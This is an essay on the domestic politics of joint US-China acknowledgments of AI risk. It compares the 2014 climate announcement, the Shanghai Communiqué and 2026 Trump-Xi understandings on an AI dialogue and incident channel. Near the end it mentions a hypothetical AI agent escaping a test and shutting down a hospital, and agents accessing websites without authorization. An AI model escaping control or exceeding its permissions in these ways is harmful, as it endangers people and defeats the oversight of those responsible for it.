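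Judging a proposal by who supports it can be reasonable. *Preferring balanced vs advantageous peace agreements* (2010) points out that people unsure of a proposal's worth can learn something from an opponent's support for it. A voter who knows little about AI may sensibly ask why Beijing would sign a text that did not help China. The best answer is that China could lose control of its own AI systems, so both countries can benefit from admitting the danger.

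*The Price of Peace* (Kertzer, Rathbun and Rathbun, 2019) gives reason to doubt that China's signature would reassure hawks about Chinese intentions. It reports two survey experiments on how Americans interpreted costly signals, which are acts that a government would be unlikely to take if it were insincere. Both experiments concerned the 2015 agreement in which Iran accepted limits on its nuclear program in return for sanctions relief.

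The respondents who needed the least reassurance were the most likely to change their beliefs about Iran, so the signals pushed Americans further apart. By the same logic, China's signature would mostly impress people already willing to work with China, so r would be high among moderates and low among hawks. The signature would also be a weaker signal than Iran's concessions, because China can admit that AI is dangerous without giving anything up.

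None of these experiments involved a warning about AI, but a researcher could measure r and S by showing randomly chosen groups different versions of the same news. The approval figures below are invented.

| What respondents read | Approval of the president | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|
| The president says nothing about AI risk | 50% | The baseline |
| He acknowledges the risk alone | 45% | G = 50 − 45 = 5 |
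| He acknowledges it alone, and China separately does the same | 48% | rG = 48 − 45 = 3, so r = 0.6 |
| He and Xi sign one text with the same words | 46% | S = 48 − 46 = 2 |

In this example, reciprocity raises approval by 3 points and association with China lowers it by 2, so the joint statement does slightly better than the unilateral one. The separate Chinese admission allows the researcher to measure these effects individually, because it gives respondents reciprocity without a shared signature. The researcher would also have to ask respondents whether the president had conceded anything, since approval combines several reactions.

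### The climate announcement of November 2014

The joint announcement on climate change that Barack Obama and Xi Jinping issued in Beijing on 12 November 2014 was a test of reciprocity as political cover. Opponents of American climate policy had long argued that cutting US emissions was pointless while China's kept growing. Obama needed an answer to that argument because Republicans had won control of the Senate eight days earlier.

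The two presidents signed up to different targets in one text.

| Country | What it said it intended to do | By when |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Cut greenhouse gas emissions to 26–28% below their 2005 level | 2025 |
| China | Stop its carbon dioxide emissions from growing, and try to do so earlier | Around 2030 |
| China | Get about 20% of its energy from sources other than fossil fuels | 2030 |

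The White House tried to show that China's promise was substantial. It estimated that China would need 800 to 1,000 gigawatts of new nuclear, wind, solar and other zero-emission capacity by 2030. That was more than the capacity of all the coal-fired power plants then operating in China, and close to the total generating capacity of the United States. In his State of the Union address two months later, Obama told Congress that China had committed for the first time to limiting its emissions.

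Xi's public pledge directly countered the complaint that America was acting alone. A senator who said that China was doing nothing now had to explain the pledge away. Obama also cited the announcement in Australia, telling an audience that if the United States and China could agree, the world could agree.

Mitch McConnell, who was about to become Senate majority leader, responded within hours that the agreement, as he read it, required China to do "nothing at all for 16 years", while American regulations were already creating havoc in his coal-mining state of Kentucky. James Inhofe of Oklahoma, the incoming chairman of the Senate's environment committee, called the deal a "non-binding charade" and did not believe that China would meet its targets.

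McConnell's description was misleading. A country cannot stop its emissions from growing in 2030 by waiting until 2030 to act, because power plants take years to build and run for decades. The text was also no more binding on the United States than on China, since both governments had only stated what they intended to do. But his argument was simple, and the pledges did differ. The United States had promised a cut by 2025, while China's emissions could keep rising until about 2030.

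The announcement therefore changed the criticism without ending it. Republicans could no longer say that China had made no commitment, so they argued that its commitment came too late or would not be kept. McConnell's complaint about regulation in Kentucky did not depend on China, so even an equal Chinese pledge would not have answered it. In the formula, reciprocity can reduce only the part of G that comes from a sense of unfairness. An American AI company that opposes regulation would likewise dislike an official warning no matter who else signed it.

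Obama kept to the policy and issued another joint statement with Xi in Washington in September 2015, when China announced plans for a national carbon market. Nearly every country adopted the Paris climate agreement that December. But the political cover did not outlast Obama's presidency. When Trump announced in June 2017 that he would leave the Paris agreement, he complained that China could do "whatever they want for 13 years". Like McConnell, he was counting to 2030. The United States rejoined under Biden in 2021, and Trump ordered a second withdrawal in January 2025.

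It is hard to say how much political damage the Chinese pledge spared Obama, because he could not run for president again and most Republicans would have opposed his climate rules anyway. The announcement is better evidence of how critics respond to reciprocity than of how many voters it persuades. Critics look for differences between the two sides' obligations and attack those.

### The same words at the same moment

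An acknowledgment of AI risk would be harder to attack in the way McConnell attacked the climate announcement. Both governments would issue the same sentence on the same day, and neither would have a later deadline or an easier target. Reagan and Gorbachev's 1985 sentence on nuclear war had the same advantage. A critic could still argue that the acknowledgment would slow American companies more than Chinese ones, but the text itself would treat both countries equally.

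Inhofe's objection would apply more strongly to a statement on AI risk than it did to the climate pledges. Outsiders can judge whether China is keeping a climate promise by estimating its emissions and counting its power plants, but they have no comparable way to check whether Xi believes that AI might escape human control. The president would therefore have no evidence to rebut a critic who said that China signed only to encourage Americans to slow down.

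If both countries sign the same wording, critics have one less reason to call the exchange unfair, but they can more easily call it worthless. Fairness may matter more to a moderate who mainly wants both countries to say the same thing. A hawk who wants proof of Chinese conduct will probably give China little credit for its signature. A promise that inspectors could check would address that objection, but negotiators would then have to agree on terms that critics could compare.

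As a smaller step, the two governments could agree to publish the full sentence in English and Chinese on the same day through their official media. Americans could at least check the next morning whether People's Daily had printed it and whether the Chinese wording matched. If both were true, that would prove Xi had told Chinese officials and citizens about the danger in the same words the president had used with Americans, though not that he believed the warning.

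## Separate texts and oral understandings in place of a joint statement

A president who worries about the reaction to signing a one-sentence statement with Xi can choose a weaker alternative. The two governments can put their separate views into one document, publish separate accounts of a meeting, or make an oral agreement with no written text. Each option makes critics at home easier to answer, partly because it gives the other government less to rely on.

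### The Shanghai Communiqué

At the end of Nixon's visit to China in February 1972, the two governments issued one document in which they openly disagreed. Kissinger had brought a more conventional draft to Beijing the previous October, but Premier Zhou Enlai rejected it. Kissinger later recalled Zhou comparing it to the bland texts that the Soviet Union signed without meaning to keep. Zhou proposed that each side state its own position instead.

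Some passages in the finished communiqué begin "The U.S. side stated" and others begin "The Chinese side stated". The two governments endorsed different peace plans for the Vietnam War, in which American forces were still fighting. The Chinese also declared that "wherever there is oppression, there is resistance", which Nixon could hardly have signed as his own opinion. Another part lists what the two governments agreed on, including that neither should seek to dominate the Asia-Pacific region.

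This format lowers the association cost, because a president can sign a document with Beijing without endorsing Beijing's opinions. It does less to lower the concession cost. In its own paragraph on Taiwan, the United States acknowledged that Chinese on both sides of the Taiwan Strait maintained that there was one China and that Taiwan was part of it. It said it "does not challenge that position" and named the withdrawal of all American forces from Taiwan as its ultimate goal. Conservatives could attack these statements as concessions even though they appeared only in the American part of the text.

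Neither government could write its own paragraphs entirely as it wished. Shortly before publication, State Department officials noticed that the American paragraphs reaffirmed defense commitments to several Asian allies but not to Taiwan. Kissinger had to ask the Chinese to reopen the text, and the negotiators removed the wording that drew attention to Taiwan's omission. He then told reporters in Shanghai that the American defense treaty with Taiwan still stood. China had not agreed to this statement, which was the one most likely to reassure Nixon's critics.

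Translators could also change how strong an admission sounded. The Chinese version of the 1972 communiqué rendered "acknowledges" as 认识到, roughly "is aware". The Chinese version of the 1979 communiqué establishing diplomatic relations used 承认, which can also mean "recognizes". A joint sentence in which both countries "recognize" that AI could escape control would give translators the same choice.

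A Shanghai-style text on AI might contain these invented statements:

- The US side stated that advanced AI systems could come to act in ways people cannot stop, and that it opposed international limits on their development.
- The Chinese side stated that AI must always remain under human control, and that restrictions on chips harm cooperation on safety.
- The two sides agreed to warn each other of serious incidents.

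Trump could sign a document with separate US and Chinese texts more easily than a bare joint sentence, because it would also record his opposition to limits. But he would lose most of the political cover that a joint sentence offers. Only the United States would have said that people might be unable to stop AI, so critics could again complain that he had made a concession and got nothing in return. He would also be signing a document that included China's complaint about chips.

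### Three understandings on AI

Since 2024 the two governments have mostly used a looser form, in which each publishes its own account of what the leaders agreed.

| Meeting | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, Lima, November 2024 | The leaders "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" | An official summary made the same point |
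| Trump and Xi, Washington, September 2026 | A "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and a channel for "SI incidents" | A dialogue on "artificial intelligence (AI)" and a channel for "AI-related incidents" |
| Trump and Xi, Shenzhen, November 2026 | Bessent, in an interview: SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions" | Xi called for AI to stay under human control, without mentioning military use |

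The American and Chinese accounts matched most closely after the Lima meeting. Asia Financial's *Biden, Xi Agree Humans, Not AI, Must Make Decisions on Nukes* reported that the Chinese summary echoed the American one on nuclear weapons. The White House also said that both leaders had stressed the need to develop military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". The nuclear sentence is narrow enough that readers can tell what it rules out, and few voters in either country would want a machine to decide on a nuclear strike. Biden and Xi could therefore agree to it at little political cost, but they set no deadline and named nobody to check compliance.

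In September 2026 the two governments described their new dialogue in nearly identical words, apart from the name of the technology. The White House said that it would "exchange views on risks and benefits related to SI", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026). In the Chinese version, from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), the dialogue would "exchange views on AI-related risks and benefits". The similarity suggests that officials had negotiated the wording, but neither government said what the risks were.

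The White House also said that the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence", while Xinhua's announcement the same day used only "AI". Trump could tell Americans that Xi had accepted his vocabulary, and Chinese readers would see no sign of it. A joint text would have required officials to agree on which term to use.

The two governments also described the dialogue's relationship to their trade talks differently. On 24 September a spokesman for China's commerce ministry said the two sides had already held their first AI dialogue as part of those talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). The White House presented the dialogue as a separate arrangement. This difference could matter in Washington, because critics who suspect a president will relax chip rules in return for an AI statement have more reason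 to worry if the same officials are negotiating both trade and AI.

A shared phrase can hide a disagreement. After their summit in Beijing in May 2026, both governments said they wanted a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". *China and the U.S. Agreed to Strategic Stability in Beijing* (Liu, 2026) compares the two readouts and concludes that the governments meant different things by it. Liu calls this a "mutually useful ambiguity" that let Washington advertise deals and Beijing advertise a doctrine. It is useful because neither leader has to defend the other's interpretation at home.

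### What Bessent said about Shenzhen

The November understanding on military AI is the weakest of the three, because the only detailed American account of it comes from Bessent's remarks on television. On 20 November he told CNBC that the two leaders had agreed that people must always take part in "any military decisions that SI makes" and that SI must not carry out major military actions on its own. Later in the interview he said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (Frudd 2026, *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous*).

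The rule about "any military decisions" would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the rule about launching a "major military operation" would let the drone choose its own targets once a general had ordered the attack. Bessent did not define "major". "Involved" is also weaker than the "human control" of 2024, since an officer who approves a computer's recommendation without time to examine it is involved but has little control.

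Kitsch Liao, of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub, told VOA that commanders could come to rely on machine recommendations under the pressure of war unless governments clearly define which decisions humans must make. He supported the understanding for that reason, but thought researchers still lacked concrete scenarios of how AI errors could start or prolong a war. Nobody has published a definition of those decisions that is specific enough for an American or Chinese officer to know what to do differently.

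In Xinhua's account, carried by Global Times, Xi alone called for human control, and he did not limit the call to weapons. The Chinese readout did report that both sides had pledged more cooperation on AI, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Trump's descriptions were closer to China's than Bessent's were. He told Fox News that he and Xi "both want regulations, moderate regulations for safety purposes", although he would oppose any that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". He told NBC they had agreed that guardrails were good, and the next day he told reporters about "joint guardrails". In the same week he had told APEC leaders that he opposed "globalist" regulation. Because there was no agreed wording, he could describe the conversation differently to each audience.

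Bessent used the same freedom to reassure hawks. He said the understanding had "nothing to do with competition", that the United States had to stay ahead, and that Chinese models were dangerous. In Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*, he also defended the new restrictions on Chinese companies' remote access to chips. Xi would not have signed a document containing those remarks, but in an interview Bessent could announce an agreement with China and criticize Chinese technology without Beijing's approval.

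### The declaration that left out AI

The two leaders were willing to sign a joint text in Shenzhen, but not one about AI. On 19 November, Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin issued a four-point declaration on peace, which does not mention AI. In Xinhua's English text, the leaders "reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". They also promised a dialogue on nuclear risks, called for reform of the United Nations, planned to increase fuel supplies and said that international courts must not abuse their jurisdiction.

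Even here, the governments made small changes for their own readers. In *Trump, Xi, Putin agree to peace declaration, pledge nuclear risk talks*, Ozimek (2026) found that the three published versions differed mainly in the order of the leaders and countries. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) names Trump first and calls Xi "State Chairman", while the Chinese version names Xi first and calls him "President". Governments can evidently change name order and titles without disputing the substance.

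The nuclear sentence was easy to agree on because it was old. Reagan and Gorbachev had issued it in 1985, and all five permanent members of the UN Security Council had repeated it in January 2022. Governments can sign it again without explaining a change of mind. A first joint sentence about losing control of AI would lack that advantage, although later presidents could repeat it just as easily.

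The reaction in Washington is some evidence about the association cost. Chuck Schumer called the summit "a historic embarrassment" and accused Trump of bowing down to adversaries "for a photo op", according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). In the quoted remarks he attacked the meeting, not the sentence on nuclear war. But Russia was still fighting in Ukraine, so Putin's presence probably explains much of his anger. His reaction therefore cannot show how Congress would treat a text signed with Xi alone.

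Trump drew this criticism even though the declaration left out AI. Once he had met Xi and Putin and signed a text with them, a fifth point on AI might have added little to the association cost. It could still have added to the concession and inconsistency costs, since some Republicans would have seen it as a step toward slowing American companies. Disagreement with Beijing or Moscow about the wording could also explain why AI was left out.

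### What the governments have to do

None of the three AI understandings requires either government to limit a model. In September the two governments agreed to meet again and to set up a channel for warning each other about incidents. These are the clearest commitments because an observer can check whether the governments have kept them.

The September announcements scheduled the next exchange for November. VOA reported beforehand that it was likely to take place around or during the APEC summit. On 19 November China's commerce ministry announced that the new Board of Trade had held its first meeting by video on 13 November, but the Straits Times report on the announcement does not mention a meeting on AI. By 24 November, news coverage of the summit had described the leaders' conversation about AI but not a separate session of the dialogue.

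The announcements were too vague for critics to prove a breach, since either government could claim that the leaders' conversation was the promised exchange. The Korea Times had suggested in September that the date probably referred to the leaders' November meeting. If so, the governments kept their commitment. If they had meant a meeting of specialists, there is no public evidence that one took place, though the month was not yet over.

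Each government could also announce the same small step several times, which gave leaders several pieces of good news. In May, Beijing confirmed that there would be a formal AI dialogue, according to South China Morning Post's *China and US to hold dialogue on AI governance, Beijing confirms* (2026). Chinese officials reported a first session in September, the White House then announced that the two countries had established the dialogue, and in November Bessent told an American audience that they had "begun that important work".

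The November rule on weapons is harder to check, even if both governments accept it. In September, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command to expand the American military's use of AI and drones. He could build the command and still keep a human "involved" in launching every major operation. An outsider would need access to classified procedures to know whether either country was following the rule.

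### Why a statement that costs nothing tells the rival little

In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), Fearon distinguished two ways leaders make their intentions believable, tying hands and sinking costs. A leader ties his hands by arranging to suffer later if he breaks his word, as with an audience cost. He sinks costs by immediately paying something he cannot recover, such as the expense of mobilizing an army.

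In an invented example, two leaders each say they want to work with a rival against loss of control over AI. A leader who stays silent gets zero points. The concerned leader fears AI and would gain 10 points if the rival believed him. The opportunist does not fear AI, but would gain 4 points if the rival believed him and slowed down. If they promised to test powerful models before release, the concerned leader would lose no points, because he would test them anyway, but the opportunist would lose 5 points by keeping the promise.

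| Statement | Concerned leader | Opportunist | What the rival can conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Costs nothing | 10 | 4 | Nothing, because both make the statement |
| Costs 6 points immediately | 10 − 6 = 4 | 4 − 6 = −2 | Only a concerned leader would make it |
| Costs 6 points if he breaks a promise to test | 10 | −1 if he keeps the promise, −2 if he breaks it | Only a concerned leader would make it |

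The concerned leader does best with the promise, because he keeps it and never incurs the penalty. Fearon likewise found that leaders do better on average by tying their hands. In a military crisis, though, this also makes war more likely, because a leader who has tied his hands finds it harder to back down. A leader who tied his hands on AI might instead have to keep a testing rule after it had become useless.

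The concession, association and inconsistency costs of a joint statement work like sunk costs, because the president starts to incur them as soon as the statement is public. A weaker form would provoke less anger, but his willingness to face that anger could have helped persuade Xi that he was serious. An oral understanding that nobody in Congress notices does him almost no political harm, so an insincere president could offer it just as easily.

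Accepting public anger is still an imperfect signal that a president fears AI. A president without that fear might accept the anger to get a successful summit, so Xi might learn only that he wanted a deal. Americans would learn less from Xi's signature, because Chinese censors could hide any anger it caused and state media could present the text as an achievement. Either government would give better evidence by paying staff to run an incident channel or delaying a model to test it.

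An oral promise can still be useful when the other side can check whether it was kept. During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and attorney general, privately told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its Jupiter missiles from Turkey. When the Soviets tried to put the understanding into a letter, he handed the letter back, because publication would have been politically damaging. The missiles were gone by the following April. Moscow could check that they had left, but neither Washington nor Beijing can easily check who approves the other's military decisions.

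### What common wording can still do

Statements that require no sacrifice can be useful when both sides want the same result. For example, two drivers who meet on a narrow road both want to avoid a collision, so one can believe the other's hand signal. The United States and China have opposing interests in the AI race, but neither gains if an accident starts a conflict.

The incident channel is meant for such accidents. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave VOA the example of an accidental AI-driven cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. If the hospital were in China and investigators traced the attack to American computers, American officials could quickly call to explain that an AI agent had escaped from a test. But a government that had attacked deliberately would make the same call. The American officials would be more believable if they also sent details that Chinese engineers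 could use to identify and block the agent.

Officials need common definitions before they can make such calls. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would count or what the governments would tell each other. Technology policy specialist Paul Triolo said that both governments would first have to require their major AI companies to report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. He suggested that an AI agent's unauthorized access to websites in either country might be enough to count.

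The difference between "SI incident" and "AI-related incident" could cause practical problems. The Trump administration uses "super intelligence" for AI in general, but many researchers use it only for systems far more capable than people. A Chinese official who took the American term in the researchers' sense might not think an ordinary AI agent breaking into a website was serious enough to report. The governments could avoid this by listing examples of reportable incidents in both languages, without agreeing on which term their leaders should use in public.

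Melanie Sisson of Brookings divided possible incidents into accidents during AI research and deliberate attacks using AI. She thought news of any incident affecting nuclear command systems should reach both leaders quickly. Officials could agree on a list of incidents like these without a joint statement by Trump and Xi. A public sentence from both leaders would still help, because it would show junior officials that they are allowed to discuss the danger with foreigners.

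Some experts doubt that the two governments can agree on much more. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said the September results might already be close to the most the relationship could bear, because China still thought it could catch up. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University thought the most realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks. If they are right, insisting on a joint statement could delay useful work on incidents. However, Triolo warned that even a channel would last only if both sides could protect sensitive information.

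### Who would punish a leader for breaking an understanding

A leader who breaks a vague understanding may face very little punishment at home. *Promises or Policies?*, published by Chaudoin in 2014, reported a survey experiment on American trade policy that varied whether a president's decision would break an international agreement. Respondents with firm opinions about trade reacted little to the breach and mostly judged the policy itself. Those without firm opinions punished the president for breaking the agreement.

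If Americans respond to AI agreements in the same way, supporters of faster AI development would forgive a president who ignored an understanding with China, and supporters of a pause would condemn him mainly because they opposed the policy. Any audience cost would have to come from people with no firm opinion. They are likely to pay less attention, so they would need a simple account of what he had promised. A signed sentence could provide that more easily than Bessent's three descriptions of the Shenzhen rule.

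A president can also excuse a reversal by citing new information. *When Backing Down Is the Right Decision* (2012), by Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz, describes survey experiments in which a president threatened force and then did not use it. He lost less support when he explained that new information had changed his mind. His party made much less difference. Levy and colleagues later found a similar benefit from citing new information. With an oral understanding on AI, a president might not need the excuse, because critics would first have to prove what he had agreed to.

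Trump distanced himself from cooperation almost as soon as the White House announced it. On 26 September, the day after Xi's visit ended, he said, "They want to stop our progress", and that he would "rather not integrate", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). He also said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", and on 29 September he vowed never to "stifle" AI.

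Reports differ on whom he meant by "they". If he meant the Chinese, he was accusing them of bad faith within a day of agreeing to talk to them about risks. If he meant Americans who want to slow AI down, he was repeating his earlier complaint about a conspiracy. Either way, he broke no commitment, because he had agreed only to a dialogue and a channel for incidents.

The remarks gave Beijing good reason to doubt how much Trump cared about the dialogue, since he had given up so little to announce it and could belittle it so quickly. But the dialogue continued. Bessent was promoting it again by 11 November, and Trump discussed AI with Xi in Shenzhen eight days later.
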